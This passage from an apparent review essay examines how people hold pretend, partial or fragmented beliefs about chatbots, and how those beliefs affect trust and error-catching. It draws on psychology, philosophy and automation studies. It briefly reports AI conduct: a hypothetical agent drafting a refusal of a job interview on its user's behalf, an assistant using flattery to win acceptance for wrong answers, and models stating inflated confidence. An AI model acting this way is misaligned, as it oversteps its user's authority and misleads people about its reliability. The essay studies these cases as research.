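Clark and Fischer's account can also explain some odd answers. In a study they discuss, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie and then answered questions about it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings and 89% said that a person could sell it, so at least 49% said both. Clark and Fischer suggest that the feelings belong to the character, while the thing that can be sold is the machine. But the two answers are compatible even without this theory, since people sell dogs, which have feelings. The participants found it harder to say whether Robovie was alive. Thirty-eight per cent would not commit to an answer,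 and one described it as "half living, half not".

People who are pretending can be expected to stop when something real is at stake. For example, theatergoers watching *Hamlet* don't call an ambulance when Polonius is stabbed. In 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, and he sought legal representation for it before Google dismissed him. By this test, he was not pretending. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls attributions like Lemoine's "unironic" because the speaker means them literally, and calls those made in play or fiction "ironic". He suspects that many users of companion apps are somewhere in between, or are themselves unsure how seriously to take what they say.

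Shevlin also doubts that people can keep up a pretence with such apps for long. Readers can easily remember that a novel is fiction, but a companion chatbot says "I", uses emotional language and follows routines for building a relationship. Its user has to keep suppressing the social reflexes that its designers want to trigger. Carroll (2023) objects in *When Pinocchio becomes a real boy*, a reply to Clark and Fischer, that interactive technology blurs the line between the character and the prop. A puppet's audience knows that somebody else is doing the talking, but a chatbot's character and its machinery produce the same words. Those words can also have real effects, because a user can miss a train if a pretend friend gives the wrong departure time.

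Researchers could also compare rested people with people who are tired or distracted. Reeves and Nass thought that consciously treating a machine as human takes effort and tends to stop when people are distracted, while an automatic response continues. If distracted users thank a chatbot as often as attentive ones, deliberate pretence looks less likely. The test would not be decisive, because Clark and Fischer accept that parts of the process, such as understanding speech, are automatic.

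### Half-beliefs and gut reactions

Both explanations so far assume that the user simply believes the chatbot is a program. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks there is often no simple answer to what a person believes. *In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel, 2001) argues that sometimes it is not quite right to say either that a person believes something or that they don't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, a later paper, gives the example of a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if they were not.

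Schwitzgebel treats a belief as a set of tendencies to say, feel, expect and do certain things. Most believers have nearly the whole set, and an in-between believer has only part of it. Suppose a user says that a chatbot feels nothing, but apologises to it after an argument, feels relieved when it answers kindly, and can't decide whether it would be wrong to delete it. On this view, a full list of these tendencies completely describes what the user believes, so even a better questionnaire could not reveal a hidden true belief.

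This account describes a mixed pattern without explaining it. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, rejects it in favour of the view that beliefs are representations stored in the mind, which cause the pattern. The cause matters for oversight because we would like to know in advance when a user will treat the chatbot as a person. The description would also be wrong for a user who flinches now and then but whose words, plans and bets all fit the belief that the chatbot is a program.

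The philosopher Tamar Gendler calls the mental state behind such a flinch an "alief". An alief is automatic, comes from association, usually involves feelings and an urge to act, and does not depend on reasons. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2008) begins with the Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors believe it is safe, or they wouldn't step onto it, yet some cling to the side. In experiments Gendler describes, people were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces, or soup from a brand-new bedpan, although they had no doubt that the food was clean.

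Gendler denies that these are in-between beliefs. If asked, the visitor will say that the glass will hold, and she will bet money on it. Similarly, a user who winces after insulting a chatbot may believe that it is a program while alieving something like "I've hurt someone". Unlike a mindless habit, this reaction should persist when the user is reminded that the chatbot is a program, since people hesitated over the soup even while thinking about how clean the bedpan was.

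Alief explains a wince or a reflexive "thank you" well, but it explains planned actions poorly. Someone who cancels a holiday so that a chatbot won't be lonely has had plenty of time for the gut reaction to pass.

### Two maps of one system

The philosopher David Lewis used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs cannot all be true. In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis (1982) explains that his beliefs were broken into overlapping fragments and that different fragments "came into action in different situations". Each fragment was consistent, and he did not notice the contradiction because the conflicting fragments never came up together.

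Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, compares a person's beliefs to an atlas whose pages serve different purposes, rather than to the single map that philosophers often imagine. He argues that allowing contradictions on a single map would not explain Lewis's behavior, because Lewis never acted as if he thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. He acted sensibly both on the street and by the railway, using a different picture in each place. Similarly, an AI user might assume at work that a chatbot invents sources, but assume in the evening that it has looked up what it says about a rash.

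Different sets of beliefs can guide a person's behavior at the same time. Egan adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about a chess player who can play an excellent game while sincerely telling his classmates to make bad moves. One set of beliefs guides his play and another guides his advice. In the same way, a user could accurately explain the limits of chatbots to a colleague while relying on one far too heavily.

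Of these explanations, fragmentation most clearly involves contradictory beliefs. One can also test for it by asking the person to consider the two beliefs together. When Lewis did this, he changed his mind at once and concluded that both the street and the railway ran northeast–southwest. A user with fragmented beliefs should also notice the conflict and want to resolve it. A user who was only pretending will see nothing to resolve, and one with an alief may agree that the reaction makes no sense but keep having it.

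Egan admits that fragmentation can "explain" any behaviour if a theorist may add a new fragment for every situation. Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, argues that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, does not refer to anything psychological. To meet this objection, researchers would have to say beforehand which situations call up which belief, and then find the same pattern in the same people on another day. None of the chatbot studies described so far did this, so fragmentation remains a plausible idea about AI users with little direct evidence.

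### Ten attitudes behind one sentence

The same problem arises when people do say that an AI has a mind. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that the sentence "this chatbot is conscious" might express. He orders them roughly by how committed the speaker is to the claim, first in speech and then in thought. The table groups them by how far the speaker relies on the claim in their own reasoning.

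| Reliance on the claim | Attitude | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Strategic pretence | A company hints at it to attract customers |
| None | Conformist affirmation | A survey respondent gives the answer that seems expected |
| None | Allegiance affirmation | A member of a fan forum says it to show loyalty |
| In imagination only | Imaginative affirmation | A user treats it as true to enjoy the conversation |
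| As a working assumption | Acceptance | A user acts as if it were true, to be on the safe side, without judging that it is |
| In some respects only | In-between belief | A user sincerely says it, but in reaction-time tests associates chatbots with words like "unaware" |
| As a belief that evidence can change | Unbiased belief | A newcomer infers it from a very human-like conversation |
| As a belief protected from evidence | Biased belief | A lonely user explains away every reason for doubt |
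| As a fixed and harmful belief | Non-bizarre delusion | A user is certain that the chatbot loves them, even as this destroys their marriage |
| As a fixed and harmful belief with fantastical content | Bizarre delusion | A user is certain that the chatbot is a god |

Peters's example of strategic pretence is the company behind the companion chatbot Replika. The company markets Replika as a friend that cares, but states in its help section that Replika is not sentient.

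In Peters's view, only biased beliefs and the two kinds of delusion are clearly irrational, and in-between belief is a borderline case. The newcomer is probably wrong, but has drawn a reasonable conclusion from limited evidence and would drop it after learning more. The first three attitudes are not beliefs, although Peters blames people who mislead others through strategic pretence or shows of allegiance.

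Peters drew the list from philosophy and psychology, not from data on chatbot users, so we cannot use it to estimate how common each attitude is. It also deals mainly with attitudes that people can report, so it barely covers alief. It does not separate fragmented beliefs from in-between ones, although fragmented beliefs should produce a consistent pattern within each situation and in-between beliefs need not.

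The differences become practical when a user has to check what an AI has done. Suppose that Dana tells a friend, "My assistant really cares about me." Peters would count this as an indirect claim that it is conscious, since people usually take caring to involve feeling. The assistant is an AI agent with access to her email. Dana has mentioned that she is exhausted, and it has drafted a message turning down a job interview. What she does next should depend on what she meant:

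- **Imaginative affirmation:** Dana treats the caring as real only while they chat. She reads the draft as she would read any program's output, sees that it is a mistake and deletes it without a second thought.
- **Acceptance:** She has decided to treat the assistant as if it had feelings, in case it does. This gives her no reason to trust its judgement about the interview, so she deletes the draft here too. But she may do it apologetically, and she may hesitate if correcting the problem means wiping the assistant's memory.
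- **Biased belief:** She wants to be cared for and protects the belief that she is. A careless mistake would count against it, so she looks for a reason why the assistant was right, perhaps that it knows her better than she knows herself. She may send the message.

These predictions follow from the definitions and are not findings. The last is the least certain, because an assistant can be caring without being competent. People often overrule relatives who love them, and Dana could firmly believe that her assistant is devoted to her but bad at judging job offers. A study of oversight would need to ask about both devotion and competence. A survey that recorded only her sentence could not distinguish the three cases.

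### Is it irrational to hold several models?

If a person's beliefs about an AI contradict each other, at least one of them is false. Philosophers often add that inconsistent confidence can lead someone to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Suppose a user is 70% confident in the evening that a chatbot is conscious and 20% confident the next morning, having learned nothing in between. In the evening she thinks it fair to pay $7 for a ticket that pays $10 if the chatbot is conscious. In the morning she thinks it fair to sell the ticket for $2. If she makes both trades, she loses $5 whether or not the chatbot is conscious.

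A more serious problem for oversight is that people with fragmented beliefs may fail to combine what they know. Lewis pointed out that a person may not believe a conclusion when its premises are in different fragments. Suppose a tenant knows from her job that chatbots invent court cases. At home, she knows that a chatbot's advice about her lease relies on a court case. If she never has both facts in mind at once, she won't conclude that the case may not exist.

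Egan replies that fragmentation can limit the damage from bad beliefs. Someone who tends to form beliefs unreliably may be better off if those beliefs affect only one part of their life. A user who believes a chatbot's flattery in the evening but ignores it when making decisions at work is better off than one who believes it all day. This defence shows only that being partly wrong can be better than being wrong throughout. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, claims more broadly that drawing on inconsistent beliefs is generally better than forcing them all to be consistent. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop a theory of rational choice for fragmented minds, in which one person has several sets of probabilities, each tied to a different kind of choice, and nobody has to see every logical consequence of what they believe.

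The case for using several mental models of an AI seems stronger when even experts disagree about the system. Peters reports that most experts see little or no evidence that current chatbots are conscious. Shevlin describes experts as deeply divided over whether AI could be conscious, and over whether current systems have internal states that represent the world. Users still have to predict what a chatbot will do, and Shevlin points out that they can do this quite well by thinking of it as a helpful assistant with beliefs and goals. But this approach sometimes fails badly. When Anthropic had an instance of Claude run a vending machine in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. That claim is easier to understand if we think of Claude as a program that has learned to continue human writing.

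People can rationally use each picture where it works. Scientists still use Newtonian mechanics without believing it is exactly true, which is one of Peters's examples of acceptance. Kempton's valve theorists also found a false theory useful, although they believed it. A person who merely uses two models for different purposes has not contradicted themselves, and neither has someone who is unsure whether chatbots are conscious. Disagreement among experts justifies that uncertainty, but it does not justify being sure of one answer one day and the opposite the next. Nor does it make more settled questions uncertain, such as whether a company stores its users' messages.

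Anyone with several models also has to use the right one at the right time. Egan retells a story from a friend who, when a power cut turned off his television, went upstairs to check his email on his computer instead. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but he didn't think of it when he needed to. In the same way, a user who knows that chatbots invent references can forward a chatbot's reference without checking it. Egan leaves open whether such a lapse is irrational or some other kind of failure. Either way, this user already knows about invented references, so a reminder at the moment of forwarding seems more likely to help than another lecture.

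## How do unstable beliefs affect how far people trust an AI?

A user who thinks of a chatbot as an expert in the morning and as a mere text generator in the evening will probably trust it more in the morning. That does no harm if the chatbot is better at the user's morning tasks. Unstable beliefs become a problem for oversight when they make trust rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the system's reliability. Experiments show that people's trust often matches reliability poorly, but we can explain most of these results without supposing that anyone switches between mental models.

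### Calibration and resolution

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match the person's trust. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

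Lee and See describe two ways trust can fail to match a system. Trust is poorly calibrated when a person trusts the system more or less than its abilities justify. People who trust it too much tend to misuse it, and people who trust it too little tend to neglect it. Trust has poor resolution when it doesn't vary enough between what the system does well and what it does badly. Someone who is equally confident in a chatbot's spelling and its legal citations has poor resolution, even if that confidence is right on average.

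Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on 50 tasks and 60% of the time on 50 others. A user can't tell which answers are wrong and accepts answers at a rate equal to their trust. If their trust matches the AI's reliability, they accept 95% of the answers on the reliable tasks, of which 5% are wrong, and so let through 50 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 2.4 errors. On the unreliable tasks they let through 50 × 0.60 × 0.40, or 12 more. The table compares this user with one who trusts the AI equally on all tasks and one who trusts it more on the unreliable tasks.

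| Trust | On the reliable tasks | On the unreliable tasks | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 95% | 60% | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Flat | 77.5% | 77.5% | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Reversed | 60% | 95% | 20.5 | 20.5 |

All three users have an average trust of 77.5%, which is also how often the AI is right. A survey that asked only how much they trusted it overall would find all three perfectly calibrated. In general,

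errors accepted = N × [T × (1 − R) − C]

where N is the number of tasks, T is average trust, R is average reliability, and C is the covariance between trust and reliability, which is positive if trust tends to be higher on the tasks where the AI does better.

A user might switch at random, regardless of the task, between thinking of the AI as an expert, which she trusts 95%, and as a text generator, which she trusts 60%. C is then zero on average, so she lets through about 17.4 errors, the same as the user whose trust never changes. Her switching helps if she thinks of the AI as an expert mainly on the reliable tasks, and does harm if she does so mainly on the unreliable ones. In the extreme version of the harmful case, she becomes the reversed user.

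The acceptance rule is artificial, since a sensible user would be more suspicious of answers on the unreliable tasks. The matched user rejects 22.5 answers on average. If all of those were on the unreliable tasks, 13.5 errors would get through instead of 14.4.

Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. Functional specificity means that a person trusts or distrusts particular functions of a system, not just the whole. Temporal specificity means that trust follows moment-to-moment changes in what the system can do. Someone whose trust has high temporal specificity may seem fickle but be right to change how much they trust the system. Fabes and colleagues list silent model updates among the unseen influences on chatbot users. If an update makes a chatbot worse, a user whose trust stays the same is making a mistake.

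People base their trust in a system on what it does, how it works and why somebody built it, and they use each of these to guess at the others. Lee and See also expect trust to fall if these guesses conflict. One of their examples concerns trust in people, since it comes from research on managers whose actions did not match the intentions they conveyed. The prediction presumably holds only if the person notices the conflict. Someone whose beliefs are in separate fragments, like Lewis's beliefs about the streets of Princeton, might not notice it and could go on trusting the system fully.

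### Can users tell which answers are wrong?

Autopilots and factory controllers do a limited range of things, but a chatbot will answer almost any question, often with the same apparent confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The questions came from academic tests and trivia quizzes, and most participants knew too little to work out the answers themselves.

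The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, which users normally don't see. The researchers measured resolution with a score called the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

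The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 or 0.60. That is closer to the flat user in the table above, who would score 0.5 if we count ties as half, than to the matched user, who would score 0.75.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions, probably partly because of how the questions were chosen. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions across the whole range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People who were used to a chatbot that is usually right had some reason to expect higher accuracy.

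In a second experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how sure they sounded. Participants were less confident in answers that began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", as they should be. But they were more confident when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

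Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, participants' estimates had better calibration and resolution, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps little if a person has no better way to answer the question. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

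The models in these experiments (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are well out of date. Several tests in 2026 measured newer models' confidence, but not how users respond to it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while they were right 79% of the time. Their confidence also varied less with question difficulty than their accuracy did. A user who took these statements at face value would therefore overtrust the models and also be poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

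Newer models don't reliably fix this. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, though two models did better than the human tester. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that, on the narrower task of guessing an author's age, five of six leading models gave confidence ratings that didn't predict whether they were right. These studies measured the confidence models state in words, whereas Steyvers and colleagues measured internal probabilities, so we can't compare the figures directly.

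Even good calibration would not be enough. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence score. If we use that score to filter its answers until only 5% of those left are wrong, we also discard more than half of its right answers.

### Does seeing a mind in an AI make people follow it?

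When users can't judge an answer on its merits, they have to rely on what they think of the system. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming tested whether people who see more of a mind in ChatGPT take more of its advice. In the summer of 2024, they asked 410 American adults 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

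Participants also rated ChatGPT's mind, as described earlier. Ten of the 20 mental states concerned intelligence, such as memory, and ten concerned experience, such as pleasure. Ratings averaged 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. About half the participants did this before the quiz and half after it.

The advice differed from participants' answers on 39% of the questions, and they switched to it in 58% of those cases. This hardly changed their scores, because the participants and the advice were both right about 62% or 63% of the time.

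Participants who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent took its advice more often. Those who credited it with more experience took its advice less often, though this relationship was weaker. People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). It is unclear whether this small negative correlation is real, but the data are strong evidence against a positive one.

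Both correlations are weak. Differences in consciousness ratings account for about 6% of the variation in stated trust and 1% of the variation in advice-taking. The correlations also compare people with one another, so they can't show that any one person claims to trust a conscious machine and then ignores its advice. Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on the country questions predicted fairly well who took that advice (a correlation of 0.58). Trusting ChatGPT "in general" may mean something broader, such as trusting it with a personal problem, and someone can consistently believe that a conscious AI is kind but unreliable on geography.

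The paper concludes that attributions of intelligence "enhanced trust", but the correlation could have other explanations. People who had just followed ChatGPT's advice may have rated it as more intelligent to justify following it. People who know little geography may be more impressed by ChatGPT and more willing to take advice from anyone. Only an experiment that changes what people believe, or how the system behaves, can distinguish between these explanations.

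In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence, and 58 participants each talked to all nine combinations. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points on a seven-point scale, while raising warmth increased it by only 0.6 points. Warmth had a larger effect on how human the chatbot seemed (1.3 points) than on trust. Competence did not significantly affect how human it seemed.

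Like Colombatto's results, these suggest that people trust a chatbot mostly for its ability, and can find it more human without trusting it much more. However, Kadambi and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, and did not test whether they would act on what it told them. Participants' trust also rose and fell repeatedly during the session, which was reasonable because the chatbot's behavior was changing.

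### Guessing the rest from one answer

Nobody can test a chatbot on everything, so people judge its ability from the few answers they have seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw whether it had got a different question right, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

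For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing an AI's answer to one did not change people's estimates of how it would do on the other. A small language model could partly predict the changes that did occur. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, when an AI gets an easy question wrong, people often change what they expect of it on a hard one, but a right answer barely affects their expectations.

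Vafa and colleagues show that such guesses can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user learns to give it only arithmetic. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard calculus problem and gives it all three kinds of problem. If the user asks equal numbers of each, a third of the second model's answers are wrong, even though it can do more than the first.

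They also report that when mistakes have serious consequences, GPT-4 had the worst match of eight models between what people would expect of it and what it could do. This evidence is weaker because the differences were small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392) and the expectations came from the language model that predicted people's guesses, not from people who had used GPT-4.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, offer an explanation for how people make these guesses, which they call human projection. People assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI. In their model, a person perceives the difficulty of a task for an AI as

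λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ runs from 0, for someone who judges the AI on its own terms, to 1, for someone who judges it exactly as they would a person.

To see how projection affects trust, suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student solves 99% of easy problems and 80% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 20%. If the student solves a hard problem, the probability that they are strong rises from 50% to 80%. If they then fail an easy one, it drops to 17%. Our estimate of their chance of solving the next hard problem should therefore rise from 50% to 68% after the first answer, then fall to 30% after the second.

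This is good reasoning about students. Someone who applied it to a chatbot would be very impressed one minute and dismissive the next, even though their view of how ability works had not changed. Large swings in trust are therefore not evidence that a person has inconsistent beliefs.

A person's picture of an AI can still be wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, and it failed the problems that people find easy about as often as the ones they find hard. But the 911 participants who predicted its answers expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people. Their predictions fell by 0.32 percentage points for each additional percentage point of people who got the problem wrong. Participants' predictions for human test-takers fell about twice as fast.

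Practice did not correct this in another experiment, where participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for every problem. In a final round of ten easy and ten hard problems, always choosing the AI would be expected to get 13.2 right, against 14.4 for the best plan. The mistake was less common when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box".

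Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that was highly accurate overall. Some answers reflected a misunderstanding that a person might have. For example, a parent might ask which car seat to buy and be told where in the car to put it. Other answers were just as useless but stranger, like a reply about baby food. Trust fell 75% further after the stranger errors. When participants were then offered links to the chatbot and to parenting articles, 39% of those who had seen strange errors chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others.

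People could avoid these mistakes by judging each ability separately, but they seem reluctant to do so. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. This expectation does the most harm when a system's abilities are uneven, or "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to one that looks much the same. A user with perfect calibration would know how often the chatbot makes such errors, but would still need good resolution to tell which answers are wrong.

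### Aversion and appreciation

Some researchers have found that people trust algorithms too little, and others that they trust them too much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) for algorithm aversion and Logg and colleagues (2019) for algorithm appreciation. These findings could be signs that people switch between beliefs about what an algorithm is. The same person might reject an algorithm's advice when they think of it as a rigid machine and accept it when they think of it as an impartial expert. But there are several simpler explanations.

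Part of the conflict may come from researchers comparing trust with different things. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time and a human adviser 60% of the time, and a user trusts the algorithm 80% and the adviser 50%. The same user appears to show appreciation if researchers compare trust in the algorithm with trust in the adviser, and aversion if they compare it with the algorithm's accuracy.

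The studies also used different people and different tasks. To show switching, a study would have to find both reactions in the same person. Even then, the person might have good reasons to treat two tasks differently. Someone who trusts an algorithm to forecast sales but not to choose a birthday present, for example, shows good resolution.

People may also have seen different evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues studied people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Someone who trusts algorithms at first but loses trust after seeing errors will show appreciation early on and something like aversion later. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could also explain both findings, because it makes people too impressed by success on hard tasks and too discouraged by failure on easy ones.

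Jones and colleagues' experiments with conversational AI support the explanation based on evidence. In the first, 123 students answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue for a particular answer. For some students it argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was correct.

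With this feedback, people came to follow the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. They relied heavily on the assistant from the start, and relied on it less only after seeing it make mistakes. In a later experiment, participants also followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% against 65%). Ordinary learning could account for the changes in trust in these experiments.

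When the researchers gave no feedback, people followed the unhelpful assistant 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time. An assistant's record made no reliable difference to whether people followed it, because they had no way of knowing it. Students in a pilot test had answered only 47% of the questions correctly on their own, so people could hardly judge the arguments themselves. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading them.

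In Colombatto, Birch and Fleming's study, participants who received more accurate advice were no more likely to take it, and they took it about as often in the second half of the quiz (60%) as in the first (57%). A lack of feedback may also explain this result, since the quiz did not show which country was larger. But the advice came from only ten earlier participants, so its quality may not have varied enough for anyone to notice.

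People might still switch between mental models. To test for this, researchers could give one person the same kind of task, with the same AI and the same record of successes and failures, and change only something irrelevant, such as whether the person is at work or at home. If trust went up in one setting, down in the other and back up when the person returned to the first, learning could not explain it. Researchers would also need to ask what the person believed about the AI each time, since people may just be more careful at work. If the person described the AI the same way in both settings, the cause would probably be something other than a change of mental model.

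## Do people who understand an AI better catch more of its errors?

If users often can't tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, teaching them how it works might help. Research on pilots and drivers suggests that such teaching helps when it tells people where a machine is likely to fail. The evidence on language models is thinner and less encouraging. In a study by Rismani and colleagues, people taught how a writing assistant worked left more mistakes in their letters than people taught only how to use it. To interpret results like this, we need to separate two reasons why someone might miss an error.

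### Spotting errors and being willing to object

A reviewer may miss an error because nothing looks wrong, or because something looks slightly wrong and they let it pass. Signal detection theory separates these two cases. It assumes that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but a few correct outputs look worse than a few wrong ones. The reviewer objects when the impression passes a threshold.

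Suppose that a reviewer flags 70% of an AI's errors and 10% of its correct output. If the impressions from wrong and correct outputs follow bell curves of the same width, we can measure her ability to tell them apart as

d′ = z(share of errors flagged) − z(share of correct outputs flagged)

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80. A score of zero would mean that she could not tell errors from correct output at all.

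She then takes a course on the AI and comes to see it as an expert. Afterward, she flags only 40% of its errors and 2% of its correct output. Her d′ is −0.25 − (−2.05) = 1.80, the same as before. She can still tell good output from bad equally well, but she needs stronger evidence before she objects. The table shows the effect across 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Before the course | After the course |
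|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 70 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 60 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Share of her objections that are right | 44% | 69% |

She now misses 30 more errors, twice as many as before, and raises 72 fewer false alarms. Her manager might think that the course had worked, because her objections are right more often. But the change makes things worse overall if a missed error does more than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm, which is probably true for drug doses but may not be for misplaced commas.

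People who learn more about an AI can also be right to object less often. If only 10 of the 1,000 outputs were wrong, the same change would lead people to miss 3 more errors but raise about 79 fewer false alarms. The course would then do more harm than good only if missing an error were more than 26 times as bad as raising a false alarm.

A reviewer can get better at telling good output from bad and still catch fewer errors. If the course raised her d′ to 2.1 but made her so deferential that she flagged only 1% of correct output, she would catch 41% of errors, down from 70%. To judge a course's effect, researchers need to know both how many errors people catch and how often they object to correct output. Most of the studies below don't report both.

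### Pilots and drivers

Some of the best-known evidence that understanding matters comes from aviation. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, examines why pilots lose track of what an autopilot is doing. An autopilot has several modes, and the same action by the pilot can have different effects in each. It can also switch modes without a new instruction, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude. A pilot who doesn't know the rules for these switches may take an action that suits a mode the autopilot is no longer in.

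Confusion about an autopilot's mode probably contributed to the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in 1992, which killed 87 people. The A320's pilots used the same knob to set either the angle of a descent or its speed, depending on the mode. Investigators thought it likely that the crew meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in the other mode, and so set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which was far too fast.

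Sarter and Woods argued that pilots could often handle routine flights well despite gaps in their knowledge of how the modes interacted. In the terms introduced earlier, their functional models were better than their structural ones. But Sarter and Woods also blamed cockpit displays that gave pilots too little feedback. We can't tell from a crash how much improved training alone would have helped, since a clearer display might have saved a crew with the same gaps.

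Beggiato and Krems (2013) tested the effect of information more directly in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control in relation to initial information*. They gave 51 people one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control. One was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one included problems that never occurred. Each person then drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of motorway in a simulator three times over six weeks.

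With experience, all three groups' beliefs moved towards the correct description, but their trust still depended on what they had first read. Trust grew steadily among drivers who had read the correct description, but fell among those who ran into problems they had not been told about. Drivers also tended to forget limitations they had read about but never encountered. This is worrying for oversight, because drivers have to remember rare failures without practice.

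Beggiato and Krems studied beliefs, trust and acceptance, so their results don't show which group would have braked in time. The study mentioned earlier offers more direct evidence, since drivers who understood the system were better at overriding it. A plausible reason is that someone who knows the sensors may not pick up a stationary car knows when to watch the road especially closely. In signal detection terms, that knowledge should raise d′, because it helps drivers tell dangerous situations from safe ones.

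### The cover letter experiment

Rismani and colleagues expected something similar with a writing assistant. They recruited 48 people who knew little about such tools and gave them up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers deliberately put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

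Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video about how to use the assistant. The others watched a nine-minute version, which also explained that a language model writes suggestions by continuing the text and that the software filters them before displaying them. Viewers of the longer video averaged 6.1 out of 7 on a quiz about the assistant, compared with 5.2 for viewers of the shorter one.

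But they also wrote letters with more mistakes per word, according to the grammar checker Grammarly. The difference was 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67, which is unrelated to d′). The group with the shorter video left about 1.6 mistakes per 100 words. If mistakes varied about as much in both groups, the other group left roughly 2.3.

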